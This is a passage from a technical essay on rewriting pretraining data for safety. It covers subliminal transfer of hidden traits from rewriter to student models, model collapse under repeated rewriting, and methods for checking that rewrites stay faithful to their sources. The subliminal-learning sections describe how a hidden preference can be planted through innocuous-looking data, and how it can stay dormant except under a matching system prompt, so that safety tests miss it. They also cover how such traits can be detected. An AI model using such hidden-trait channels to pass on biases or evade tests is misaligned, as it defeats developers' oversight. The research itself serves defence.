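W = W₀ + (α/r) B A,

where α sets the size of the correction, and B and A are thin matrices that limit it to r independent directions. The number r is the rank. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middling ranks, weak at very low or high ones, and absent when they trained all the weights. If that were the whole story, developers could largely ignore the problem in pretraining, which trains all the weights.

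Feng and colleagues showed that part of this pattern came from using the same learning rate at every rank, although low ranks need higher rates. When they tuned the rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 correction named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But with 500,000 different lists, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues also found transfer without LoRA, in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. So LoRA makes transfer easier to produce but isn't necessary for it.

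Feng and colleagues also found that penalties that hold a student close to its original weights increased the transfer of unwanted traits, although one might expect them to reduce it. They suggest that a hidden preference is a simple change to the model, so a student that can change only a little tends to learn it, while a student that can change more can memorise the examples instead.

Nief and colleagues also found that the preference often appeared only when the test used the same system prompt as the training. They trained one Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, using a system prompt that identified the Qwen model as ChatGPT. It named wolves 98% of the time when tested with the same prompt, but only 13% of the time without a system prompt, not far above the 9% they report as its normal rate. This is partly reassuring for developers, because a hidden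 trait may stay dormant in many situations, but a safety test that uses the wrong prompt would also miss it.

### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers when the teacher and the student came from different base models. Blank and colleagues' account predicts this, because the side effects of a steering vector differ between models. They found that a vector from OLMo made Qwen's numbers harder to predict.

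Later work shows that traits can sometimes pass between models with different pretraining. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of small experiments with such pairs, comparing each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table gives the share of students that preferred the target animal more than every control did, and the typical and largest gains among those students. "Initial weights" here means the random weights before pretraining, so only the two rows with the same model meet the theorem's first condition.

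| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (points) | Largest gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
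| OLMo, different initial weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Traits do transfer between different models, but usually only slightly. The occasional large gains are harder to interpret, because the strongest ones in Pythia often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language. Feng and colleagues tested larger models trained for chat and also found weak transfer through numbers between different base models.

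Natural text can pass a preference from one model to another more easily than numbers can. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues had a teacher model that favoured something, such as the United Kingdom, answer ordinary questions. They removed every answer that seemed to refer to it, but student models from other families still picked up the preference. Feng and colleagues attribute this to faint traces of the preference in the remaining answers, which people and LLM judges could often identify by reading the data. That would make the transfer a very subtle case of visible bias. Freely written answers leave more room for such traces than faithful paraphrases do. A rewriter that adds a lot, for example by turning insults into lessons, may therefore pass more of its own preferences to an unrelated model than one that only removes the insults.

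Choosing between existing texts can have a similar effect. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), started with a dataset in which each question has a preferred and a rejected answer. They kept the pairs for which a system prompt about owls most increased how strongly a model favoured the preferred answer. Models trained on those pairs showed a stronger preference for owls, although none of the data was written with owls in mind. Such effects also pass between different models. If a pipeline uses a model to choose among several rewrites, a bias in that model could perhaps reach the trained model even if the rewriter had none. However, these experiments trained on preferences between answers, not on rewritten documents.

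### Choosing a rewriter

The simplest precaution is to use a rewriter that doesn't share a base model with the trained model. Many of the safety projects described earlier already do this, usually for other reasons. *Safety Pretraining*, for instance, used Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite text for a much smaller model trained from scratch. Self-rewriting is riskier. Zhang, Jiang and Zou, for example, had models rewrite their own toxic answers and then trained them on the results. Companies that use their own models to write data for later versions may face a similar risk if the versions share a base model.

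Using a rewriter with a different base model also has drawbacks. The company that built the rewriter may not disclose how it was trained, and the trained model will pick up the rewriter's visible habits whether or not the two models share weights.

Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote each piece of data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. This is sensible because a trait may be obvious in the rewriter's ordinary conversation even if it is invisible in the rewrites. But a trait that looks weak in testing could still transfer strongly. In experiments where students learned from a teacher's probabilities instead of its text, Tang and colleagues used documents written in either the first or the third person to train a teacher to prefer bears. The first-person documents gave the teacher a stronger preference, but less of it passed to the students.

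The rewriter's prompt needs the same care. A constitution in a system prompt has the same role as the love of dolphins in Gisler and colleagues' experiment, so it might influence the trained model even through documents on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A developer may welcome that, but a careless instruction or a persona added to make the prose livelier might influence the model in the same way.

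Developers can also test the data for hidden traits. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, try to recover the system prompt behind a dataset. Their method first finds numerical inputs that, in place of a system prompt, make the data as predictable as possible. It then asks the model to describe those inputs in words and builds the description sentence by sentence, keeping the sentences that best predict the data. On number lists from teachers prompted to love one of four animals, the method named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It sometimes worked even on data that hadn't changed the student's preferences, so it can reveal a signal before it does harm. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes another method, which identified hidden traits and prevented their transfer without reducing performance on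 the intended task. Neither method seems to have been tested on a corpus rewritten for safety, where the rewriter's traits may come from its training rather than a short prompt.

A second model could also paraphrase the rewrites to disrupt the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that small changes to the data, including paraphrasing, destroy the signal. Gisler and colleagues describe the same evidence more cautiously, saying that transfer fell when the student's instructions were worded differently from the teacher's. Paraphrasing the rewrites could also remove more facts and variety from the text, and the second model would have traits of its own that it might pass on.

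### Subliminal learning at pretraining scale

Nobody seems to have published a test in which a model pretrained from scratch on rewritten text picks up a hidden trait of the rewriter. Tang and colleagues came closest by fine-tuning Pythia models on number lists, starting from various points in pretraining. Transfer was weak at the earlier points and rose sharply later, and students from early points learned little even from teachers that strongly influenced later students. This might mean that rewritten text does less harm early in pretraining than near the end. But each student trained only on numbers, which is very different from training on a few rewritten documents scattered among billions of ordinary ones.

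Transfer should be weak when a model is trained from scratch, because it doesn't share the rewriter's weights and most of its corpus will usually be text the rewriter didn't produce. But Feng and colleagues found that more unique data increased transfer, and a pretraining corpus may contain far more rewritten text than any of these experiments used. The risk is probably greatest when a developer continues pretraining a finished base model on text rewritten by a copy of the same model, because this combines shared weights with a large amount of data.

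Researchers could afford to test this directly, since they have already pretrained models of one or two billion parameters to study safety rewriting. They could rewrite the same documents twice with one rewriter, adding a harmless preference to its system prompt the second time, and pretrain a model on each version. They could repeat the test with different proportions of rewritten text, and with rewriters that do and don't share the trained model's base model. The results would show whether a preference that passes so easily through 10,000 paraphrases can also pass through a corpus of billions of words.

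## Repeated rewriting and model collapse

If a model picks up a hidden trait from its rewriter, and a developer then uses that model to rewrite the next corpus, the trait can pass on again. So can lost variety and altered facts. Whether such changes build up depends on what exactly gets repeated, and discussions of model collapse often mix three processes:

- In single rewriting, a rewriter changes each document once, and the developer trains a model on the result.
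- In repeated rewriting, a fixed rewriter rewrites its own last version of a text, many times over. Nobody trains a new model along the way.
- In a retraining loop, each new model writes or rewrites the corpus for the next one.

The most alarming results come from retraining loops, while nearly all published safety rewriting is single rewriting.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The simplest retraining loop uses a bell curve as the model. The curve has only a mean and a variance to learn, and each round has three steps:

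1. Draw 100 samples from the current curve.
2. Calculate their mean and their average squared distance from that mean.
3. Use those two numbers for the next curve and throw the samples away.

Step 2 gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance. It is slightly too low on average, because samples lie closer to their own mean than to the true one. With 100 samples it is too low by one part in 100, so after n rounds the expected variance, as a share of the original, is

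(1 − 1/100)ⁿ.

On average, the variance falls to 90% of its original value after ten rounds and 37% after 100. A few unusually wide runs raise this average, so most runs fall further, and a typical run is down to about 13% after 100 rounds. The mean also drifts by roughly 0.8 of the original standard deviation over 100 rounds, and later rounds don't correct this because they never use the original data.

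Larger samples slow this process. With a million samples a round, 100 rounds would lower the expected variance by only 0.01%. A real corpus is larger still, but many of its words and facts occur only a few times, so the sample of each is always small. A word that occurs on average once in 30,000 words has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 30,000. If it is absent and a model learns its vocabulary only from that sample, neither that model nor any later one in the loop can use the word.

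### Repeating the style model

In the earlier style model, y = m + a(x − m) + noise, one rewrite with a = 0.7 and noise of standard deviation 3 lowers the variance from 100 to 58. If each later round rewrites the previous round's output, a variance of V becomes 0.49V + 9. The variance falls to 37, then 27, and levels off at about 18, where each round adds as much variance through noise as it removes. If each round rewrites the original text instead, the variance stays at 58.

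In a retraining loop, the noise may shrink too, since a model trained on less varied text will probably produce less varied text. Suppose the noise each new rewriter adds has a standard deviation equal to 30% of that of the corpus it learned from. Each round of rewriting the previous version then multiplies the variance by 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so the variance approaches zero.

| Process | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
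|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rewriter, working on its last version | 100 | 58 | 37 | 27 | 18 |
| Fixed rewriter, returning to the source | 100 | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| New rewriter each round, working on the last version | 100 | 58 | 34 | 20 | 0 |
| New rewriter each round, returning to the source | 100 | 58 | 54 | 54 | 54 |

In this illustration, returning to the source matters more than keeping the same rewriter. The floor of 18 is also less reassuring than it looks, because the share of the remaining variance that comes from differences between the sources falls from 84% after one rewrite to 43% after three and below 1% after ten. By the tenth rewrite, the documents differ almost entirely because of the rewriter's random choices.

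### The first warning and later tests

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They considered what would happen to future GPT models once language models wrote much of the text online, and concluded that training indiscriminately on such text causes irreversible defects. In one experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and then trained each later generation on the output of the one before. In a 2023 version, they distinguished early collapse, in which a model loses the tails of the distribution, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original.

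Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, used a model simple enough to show where the loss comes from. It predicts each word mainly from the two before it. Le trained the first generation on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later generation on a new corpus of the same size. Rare words here are those outside the book's 1,000 most common.

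| Training data for each generation | Rare words left after 12 generations | Perplexity on real text, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's text | 20% | 7.7 times |
| 10% fresh text from the book | 49% | 2.8 times |
| 30% fresh text | 75% | 1.6 times |
| 50% fresh text | 86% | 1.3 times |
| All earlier data, including the original | 100% | 1.3 times |

A calculation based only on random sampling of words predicted the share of rare words in every generation to within 3 percentage points, so collapse in this model is the chance loss of rare words. A small amount of fresh text greatly reduces this loss. The fresh 10% contains only 15% of the rare words in any one generation, but copying preserves many of the words that earlier fresh samples restored.

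Larger models behave less predictably. When Le repeated the test with OPT-125M, perplexity rose from 47 to 102 over ten generations without fresh text, but 59% of the rare words survived, compared with the 33% expected from sampling alone. This is probably because every generation started from the same pretrained weights, which still held words the corpus had lost, whereas a model trained from scratch would learn only the words left in the corpus.

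The way a model picks each token when generating text also affects how much it degrades. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) retrained SmolLM2, a small open model, nine times on its own continuations of Wikipedia passages. Perplexity rose from 13.4 to 90.2 when the model always chose the most likely next token, but only to 14.8 when it sampled from its full probability distribution. For the older GPT-2, full sampling still doubled perplexity, from 29 to 59. Shumailov and colleagues had used beam search, which looks for the most probable text overall. In this study, it did almost as badly as always choosing the most likely token.

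### Keeping the original data

In most early experiments, each generation's data replaced all earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each new dataset to the old ones. They pretrained sequences of models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Replacing the data raised the loss on test stories at every model size, and by the eighth generation one model was inventing words such as "possibilitant". Accumulating the data kept the loss level or lowered it.

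Accumulation also gives later models more text, which could explain the benefit. To test this, the team grew the synthetic dataset at the same rate but left out the original stories. The loss still rose, though more slowly.

They then analysed a much simpler case, in which each model fits a straight-line relationship between d inputs and an output. Each round adds T examples, with random noise of variance σ² in the outputs. They took the formula for replacement from earlier work and derived the one for accumulation. The expected error after n rounds is

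replacement: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

accumulation: σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. By round i, the newest data make up only 1/i of the collection, so their noise shifts the fit 1/i as much as it would with replacement and adds 1/i² as much squared error. With d = 10, T = 111 and σ² = 1, the error starts at 0.1. After 20 rounds, it is 2.0 with replacement and 0.16 with accumulation. If the dataset grows but is purely synthetic, the terms are 1/i instead of 1/i², so the error is about 0.36 after 20 rounds and grows without limit.

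Accumulation was less successful with images. A face generator's error still rose slowly, and the generator gradually stopped producing details such as glasses. The original stories in the text experiment were also written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows that models can preserve a first corpus, but not that they can preserve the variety of human writing. *Collapse or Thrive*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, confirmed that replacing earlier data causes collapse in three more settings, including language-model fine-tuning.

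The developer rewrites harmful documents so that the model won't train on the originals, and this remedy would defeat that purpose by adding them back. But the developer can still store the originals and give them to each new rewriter, which is the "returning to the source" case in the table above.

Old sources go out of date. Le also trained models on 2,000 fictional facts, some of which changed between generations. The models gave more outdated answers when the facts changed faster. Rewriting could make this worse if it replaces an old page's dated language with modern prose, because the trained model would lose a clue to the page's age.

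### Eight meanings of collapse

Some disagreements about model collapse are about what the term means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three define it as a rise in error on real data, which may have to be catastrophic, of any size, or without limit. The other five are falling variance, smaller gains from extra data, the loss or blurring of whole categories, the loss of rare material, and output unlike anything in the real data.

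Researchers can therefore look at the same graph and disagree about whether it shows collapse. In one study of an image generator, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The study called this collapse because error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues also reinterpreted the OPT-125M experiment in the 2023 version of Shumailov's work. Perplexity rose at first, then fell and settled 12.5% to 50% above its starting level. By their reading, error didn't grow without limit and rare material didn't vanish. The result counts as collapse only because later generations of the model began to produce text that the first would never have produced.

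Their bell curve example is more surprising. If each round divides by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance, the usual correction for small samples, the expected squared distance from the original curve grows without limit. This growth comes from the drifting mean. The curve also narrows and its tails vanish in most runs, but the narrowing adds only a limited amount of error.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the predictions of catastrophe depend on developers deleting all their old data, which developers don't do. Two of them also worked on the accumulation study, so they are partly defending their own result, but their criticism of the assumption seems right. They accept that rare material is at risk. That risk is more relevant to safety rewriting, because dialect, testimony and slang are more likely to be lost than general fluency.

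### When nobody knows which text a model wrote

To limit the share of synthetic text, a developer needs to know which text is synthetic. This is often unknown for web pages, so Drayson and colleagues trained a detector of machine-written text and used its estimates to favour text that was probably human. This prevented collapse in their experiments and improved the models when the mixture contained enough human text. In a corpus rewritten for safety, however, this method would tend to exclude the rewrites. If the originals had also been removed, the model would learn less about the subjects they covered.

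*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) models this uncertainty as a mathematical game. An opponent secretly chooses a language (a set of valid strings) from a known collection and reveals valid examples one at a time. A generator replies to each example with a string, and succeeds if, from some point on, every reply is valid and new. In the replay version, the opponent may also show the generator's earlier replies, including invalid ones. The generator can recognise a string as its own, but can't tell whether the opponent is confirming that it is valid or only repeating it.

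Whether replay does harm depends on what counts as success:

- If one fixed number of different examples must be enough for every language in the collection, replay makes no difference.
- If the number may depend on the language, replay makes the task impossible for some infinite collections that were otherwise manageable.
- If the generator only has to succeed eventually, once the opponent is listing the whole language, replay is harmless for any collection whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It can defeat the generator for larger collections.
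- If the generator must name a whole language that lies inside the hidden one, replay can defeat it even when the collection is finite.

When the number is fixed, the generator wins by ignoring any example that matches one of its earlier replies, and by restricting its first replies so that they don't use up useful evidence. Racca and colleagues compare such strategies to data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering. The results support labelling synthetic text, but they don't address homogenization, because a generator would still win if it produced endlessly many new, valid sentences that were very similar to each other.

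### What happens to a text after many rewrites

Repeated rewriting can damage a text even if no model trains on it. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. They used 150 short documents from each of three collections: book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked individual facts against the original.

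In one example, Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly translated a news item into Thai and back. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from the lorry and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. In the version after ten round trips, a bus received a $50,000 fine. In the version after 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation for an accident and an explosion.

When Llama repeatedly translated the news articles, it lost facts more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. The fastest loss came from a chain in which two models translated each article through four languages and then back into English. After ten rounds, or 50 translations, only 5% of the facts were still correct.

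A smaller test is closer to safety rewriting. Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters rephrased 30 news articles 100 times, with instructions to preserve the full meaning. All three lost facts steadily, and the losses had not levelled off by the end. Llama lost facts most slowly, and a chain that mixed all three models lost them fastest. So a developer can't assume that a second rewriter will correct the first one's errors.

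In further tests with translation through French, stricter instructions and a lower temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's output is) each preserved more facts. At temperatures near zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level.

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, help explain why the losses from repeated rewriting level off. They had four models rephrase 450 opening sentences 50 times each. When a model always chose the likeliest next token, it usually fell into a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". A text in such a cycle can't lose anything more, though it may already have lost a good deal. With random sampling, the models kept producing new sentences for much longer.

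*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar cycles over 15 rounds of paraphrasing. Switching prompts or models disrupted them only slightly. Geng and colleagues found that switching prompts produced more distinct sentences, though some still recurred. Individual sentences often repeated exactly, but whole paragraphs rarely did.

They conclude that repeated rewriting can either raise or lower diversity. This is compatible with a steady loss of information about the sources. Let X and Y be the distributions of two groups' writing, and let P stand for the rewriter's probabilities of turning each text into each other text. A standard result is that

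D(XP ‖ YP) ≤ D(X ‖ Y),

where D is KL divergence, the measure of difference between distributions mentioned earlier. Passing both groups' writing through the same rewriter can never increase this difference, and usually reduces it. A chain may turn one sentence into 50 different ones while making it harder to tell who wrote the original.

Safety work uses much shorter chains of rewrites. *Safety Pretraining* rewrote its most harmful pages twice, and *Constitutional AI* revised each answer four times. Newer models would probably also lose facts more slowly than the ones in these tests.

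### Editing only the predictable tokens

One way to avoid these losses is to rewrite much less. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) first measured how much a single round of training on fully synthetic text harms a model. They pretrained GPT-2 on mixtures of human text and Cosmopedia, a corpus generated by the open model Mixtral. On one set of 11 kinds of real text, average perplexity was 21 after training on human text alone and 52 after training on Cosmopedia alone. The synthetic text also lacked the human corpus's long tail of surprising documents.

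Their alternative, token-level editing, keeps the human text and changes only tokens that a model finds very easy to predict. Llama-3-8B reads each document and calculates the probability of every token given the ones before it. The rule is then:

- if P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) < 0.99, keep the token xᵢ;
- otherwise, draw a token at random from the model's eight likeliest choices, according to their probabilities.

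The model reads the document once and doesn't write a new one, so editing takes little compute. It also keeps the unusual words that rewriting tends to remove. In the same linear regression setting as before, Zhu and colleagues show that the error stays below 2σ²d/(T − d − 1) however many rounds of editing there are. This bound is close to the one for accumulation, but they edited each corpus only once in their main experiments, so they didn't test it over repeated rounds.

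The gains were modest. In continued pretraining of OLMo-1B, editing the new text raised average scores from 38.8 to 40.9 in biomedicine, from 47.9 to 50.2 in finance and from 16.3 to 16.6 in maths. Llama-3-8B gained less than a point in both biomedicine and finance. Editing fine-tuning data added less than half a point.

Even these gains are hard to explain, because the rule changes so few tokens. If a token has a probability of at least 0.99, a random draw will return the same token at least 99% of the time. In the biomedical corpus, about 27% of tokens had a probability of 0.9 or more, so the edits should have altered fewer than 3 tokens in 1,000. Some of the improvement may be due to chance.

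As it stands, the method would do little for safety, because it chooses which words to replace by how predictable they are, whether or not they are harmful. In the sentence about the Marlovians, "filthy" is hard to predict, so it would stay. The last word of "they'd do it again" is easy to predict, so the rule might replace it, but the sentence would still be hostile. The rule might also replace a predictable insult, but perhaps only with another insult.

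A safety version of token editing would need to select tokens for harm instead of predictability. But replacing unlikely tokens can lower scores. When Zhu and colleagues edited tokens with a probability of 0.1 or less, the biomedical average was 35.7, compared with 38.7 under the usual rule. That test covered about a third of all tokens, far more than a safety filter would select in most documents, so the loss from safety editing might be acceptable. Word-by-word editing could remove isolated insults or card numbers, but not a hostile claim that runs through a whole paragraph. The rewriter in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, which copies safe passages almost exactly and rewrites unsafe ones, is a more practical way to limit the changes.

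### How safety rewriting could become a loop

Most current safety rewriting is done only once. For *Safety Pretraining*, an existing Llama model rewrote the web pages, and the model trained on the result did not rewrite anything. The method in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* comes closest to a retraining loop, because a finished model rewrites text for the next model and judges that model's output. Tan and colleagues expect the finished model typically to come from an earlier iteration of the same cycle, but their experiments covered one iteration, with a fixed rewriter and judge.

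A tighter loop failed in one of their side experiments, which continued training a model of 1.4 billion parameters on its own continuations, one for each passage, with no judge to reject bad ones. The model ended up writing meaningless strings of words or symbols. These beat the original model's text in only 2% of comparisons on ordinary passages and 0.2% on unsafe ones, but they were safe, so a developer who tested only for harm could miss a complete collapse.

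When the judge chose among 16 continuations, the win rates were 74% and 78%. A judge helps because it brings in information from outside the loop, but a badly chosen one can speed up the loss of rare material. In Le's experiments with the Darwin text, a filter that favoured text to which a reference model gave a high probability left 2% of the rare words after 12 generations, while a filter that kept a random half left 20%.

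Safety rewriting would become the kind of loop that causes model collapse if the developer used each trained model as the next rewriter, had it rewrite the already rewritten corpus instead of the originals, and stopped adding fresh text. The first change is already an attractive way to save money. The second could happen if the developer took the sensible precaution of deleting harmful or private originals once a clean version existed.

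A loop could also form without anyone planning it. Companies already train on rephrased corpora that others have released, and some of the resulting models will probably rewrite text for later corpora. If nobody records how many times a document has been rewritten, a developer could mistake a fourth version for the original.

Even then, the whole model would be unlikely to collapse, because most of the corpus would still be text that no filter had flagged. The damage would be concentrated in the flagged part, where the model's examples of anger, abuse and violence would grow more alike with each generation. Its loss on ordinary text would hardly change. A developer can prevent this damage by keeping the originals in restricted storage and having each new rewriter work from them, without ever training a model on them.

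## How to check that rewritten text is faithful to its source

A developer who keeps the originals can also compare each rewrite with its source. Maini and colleagues print one such pair to show how well recontextualization works. The source is a page from an online picture gallery about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewrite is a conversation between a parent and a child, who must discuss every idea in the original under the prompt for this format.

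| Fact in the source | In the printed part of the rewrite |
|---|---|
| The picture is a postcard | Kept |
| It shows a lynching | Kept |
| The place is Duluth, Minnesota | "our country" |
| The year is 1920 | "a long time ago" |
| There were three victims | "some people" |
| The victims were Black | Only a mention of racism |
| Two are hanging and the third is on the ground | People are hanging |
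| Postcards of lynchings were popular souvenirs | Missing |

Only two of the eight facts are fully preserved. The paper prints just the opening of the conversation, so later lines may restore some of the others. But a model trained on this opening would learn nothing about Duluth. It would also miss the most revealing fact on the page, that people bought pictures of lynchings as souvenirs.

The rewriter also added things. The mother explains that lynchings were often connected to racism, which is true and is what the developer wanted. But her phrase "people who are different from us" sets the family apart from the victims, a viewpoint that isn't in the source. The child also describes people hanging "from trees", a detail that isn't in the source either and is wrong. Without Sanctuary, a collection of lynching photographs, includes a postcard of the same killings with a handwritten note on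 the back that describes the men as "hanged to a pole". The rewriter probably added trees because they are common in accounts of lynchings.

A good check would catch the missing place and date and the invented trees, without objecting to the lesson about racism.

### Similarity scores

The simplest automatic check turns each document into an embedding and measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction:

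similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u and v are the embeddings of the source and the rewrite. The result is a single number, with 1 for identical directions. Both Duluth texts are about a lynching postcard and American racism, so they would probably score fairly high, and changing "trees" to "a pole" would hardly affect the score. Embeddings are better at catching a rewrite that has left the subject altogether, such as a chatbot's apology. The score can also fall for harmless reasons. The Duluth page ends with website clutter, including an invitation to register and comment, and removing it changes the embedding.

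BERTScore compares texts token by token. A language model gives each token an embedding that depends on the words around it. The method pairs each source token with the most similar token in the rewrite, and the average similarity of these pairs is the recall, R. Pairing in the other direction gives the precision, P. The usual score combines the two:

F = 2PR / (P + R).

An average like this can hide a serious error. If one token in 200 is wrong, and its best match has a similarity of 0.6 instead of 1, the average falls by only 0.002. A wrong year may lower the average even less, because models tend to give similar embeddings to similar numbers. Many of the models used for BERTScore also can't process more than 512 tokens. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, chose one without that limit because hospital notes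 are often longer.

### Entailment in both directions

A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is. To use this as a check, a model splits both documents into short claims and decides whether each claim follows from the other document. This gives two scores:

- precision, the share of the rewrite's claims that the source entails;
- recall, the share of the source's claims that the rewrite entails.

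Low precision indicates that the rewrite added claims, and low recall indicates that it omitted some. For the Duluth page, the table above gives a recall of 2/8, or 0.25. The source supports five of the roughly nine claims in the printed opening, so precision is about 0.56. The unsupported claims are the trees and three statements about racism and equality. The false detail about the trees and the intended lesson about racism therefore lower precision in the same way. To avoid this, a developer could have the rewriter mark its commentary, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* does with its reflections, and check only the rest.

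The scores also depend on how finely the model splits the text into claims. The sentence about two victims hanging and a third on the ground could count as one claim or as five. Still, entailment checks catch changes that similarity scores miss. They would flag the earlier rewrite of the Tarn sentence, which turned a poisoning into an accusation, because an accusation doesn't entail that the poisoning happened.

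### Questions, names and numbers

Another check has a model write questions about the source and answer each one from both versions. The score is the share of answers that match. For example, the model can answer "Where did this happen?" with "Duluth" from the source but can't answer it from the printed rewrite. The model also has to write questions about the rewrite, because questions about the source would miss details that appear only in the rewrite, such as what the men hung from.

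Question answering misses any fact the questions don't cover, which was one problem with the fact quiz on the rewritten 4chan posts. The model may also know an answer without reading either text, so a developer can first ask each question with no document and drop the ones the model gets right.

Matching names and numbers is much cheaper. A program extracts them from both texts, reports the share of the source's items that reappear in the rewrite, and lists any that appear only in the rewrite. It would find that "Duluth", "Minnesota" and "1920" are missing from the printed rewrite, but it would miss the trees, because "trees" is neither a name nor a number.

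In a good test case from *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) gave several rewriters the same short list of facts about the Gallipoli campaign of the First World War, including death tolls for soldiers of five nationalities.

| Rewriter | Death figures kept | Some other changes |
|---|---|---|
| RePro, trained for quality and fidelity | 5 of 5 | "Deaths" became "casualties"; "initial advances" added |
| The same training without fidelity rewards | 5 of 5 | A starting date of 19 May 1915 added |
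| The method from *Recycling the Web* | 5 of 5 | The assassination of Franz Ferdinand and Churchill's resignation added |
| Trained on a web-quality classifier's score | 0 of 5 | The figures became a "substantial loss of life on both sides" |

The added starting date is wrong, since the naval attack began in February and the landings in April. A program that only checked whether the source's numbers appear in the rewrite would find no errors. It would flag the date if it also listed numbers that appear only in the rewrite.

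The change from "deaths" to "casualties" is harder to detect. Military casualties usually include the wounded, so the rewrite makes the campaign seem less deadly than it was. Every number matches, and the two words have similar embeddings. A strict entailment check would catch the change, because "43,000 casualties" doesn't entail "43,000 deaths".

### LLM judges

An LLM judge compares the rewrite with its source and returns a score or a verdict. It can detect things that the other checks aren't designed to find, such as the viewpoint implied by "different from us". Its verdict depends heavily on the instructions. A judge would probably approve the Duluth conversation if asked whether it preserved the page's educational message, but would probably find most of the problems if asked to list every place, date, number and physical detail that differed.

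A judge model may share the rewriter's assumptions. If both associate lynching with trees, for example, the judge may not flag a tree that appears in the rewrite but not in the source. Liu and colleagues also caution that factuality scores can vary with the choice of judge.

A developer can test any of these checks by planting errors. The developer takes 200 rewrites that people have approved, changes one date, number or "not" in each, and counts how many the check flags. This takes little work and gives a detection rate for each type of error.

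For pages like the Duluth one, the best single check seems to be whether the source and the rewrite strictly entail each other. Matching names and numbers takes little enough compute to run on every document. Code and mathematics allow firmer tests. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) recommends running code and using formal proof checkers instead of measuring how closely the output resembles human work. A developer who removes private data from code could run each program's tests before and after rewriting.

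### Rewarding a rewriter for fidelity

RePro builds some of these checks into the rewriter's training. Yu and Xiong, whose later work on variety came up earlier, started with the small open model Qwen3-4B and used reinforcement learning on 41,000 web documents. The model wrote eight rewrites of each document, and training favoured those with above-average rewards for that document. The reward for rewriting x as y is

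3 × [quality(y) − quality(x)] + B + S + L.

- Quality is a score out of 5 from DataMan, a model that rates pretraining text.
- B is 1 if the BERTScore is at least 0.65, and otherwise 0.
- S is 1 if a language model judges that the rewrite keeps the formatting, so that a list remains a list, and otherwise 0.
- L is 1 if the rewrite is at most 1.25 times as long as the source, and otherwise 0.

Under this formula, a rewrite that fails all three fidelity tests but gains one point of quality earns 3 points, the same as an exact copy. The length test also has no lower limit, so a one-sentence summary passes it.

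The rewriter improved both quality and fidelity. Its average BERTScore was 0.75, compared with 0.69 for the untrained model with a prompt, but this is not independent evidence because training rewarded a high BERTScore. Yu and Xiong also extracted key points from the sources and found that the rewrites supported 95% of them. This test is better evidence because it was not part of the reward, but it measures only recall, so an invented detail such as the "initial advances" at Gallipoli wouldn't lower the score.

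They then trained models with 400 million parameters on equal amounts of good web text and rewrites. The scores below are averages over several tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Source of the rewrites | All 22 tasks | Commonsense reasoning | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 0.198 | 0.243 | 0.202 |
| Training without fidelity rewards | 0.195 | 0.224 | 0.204 |
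| RePro | 0.217 | 0.285 | 0.212 |

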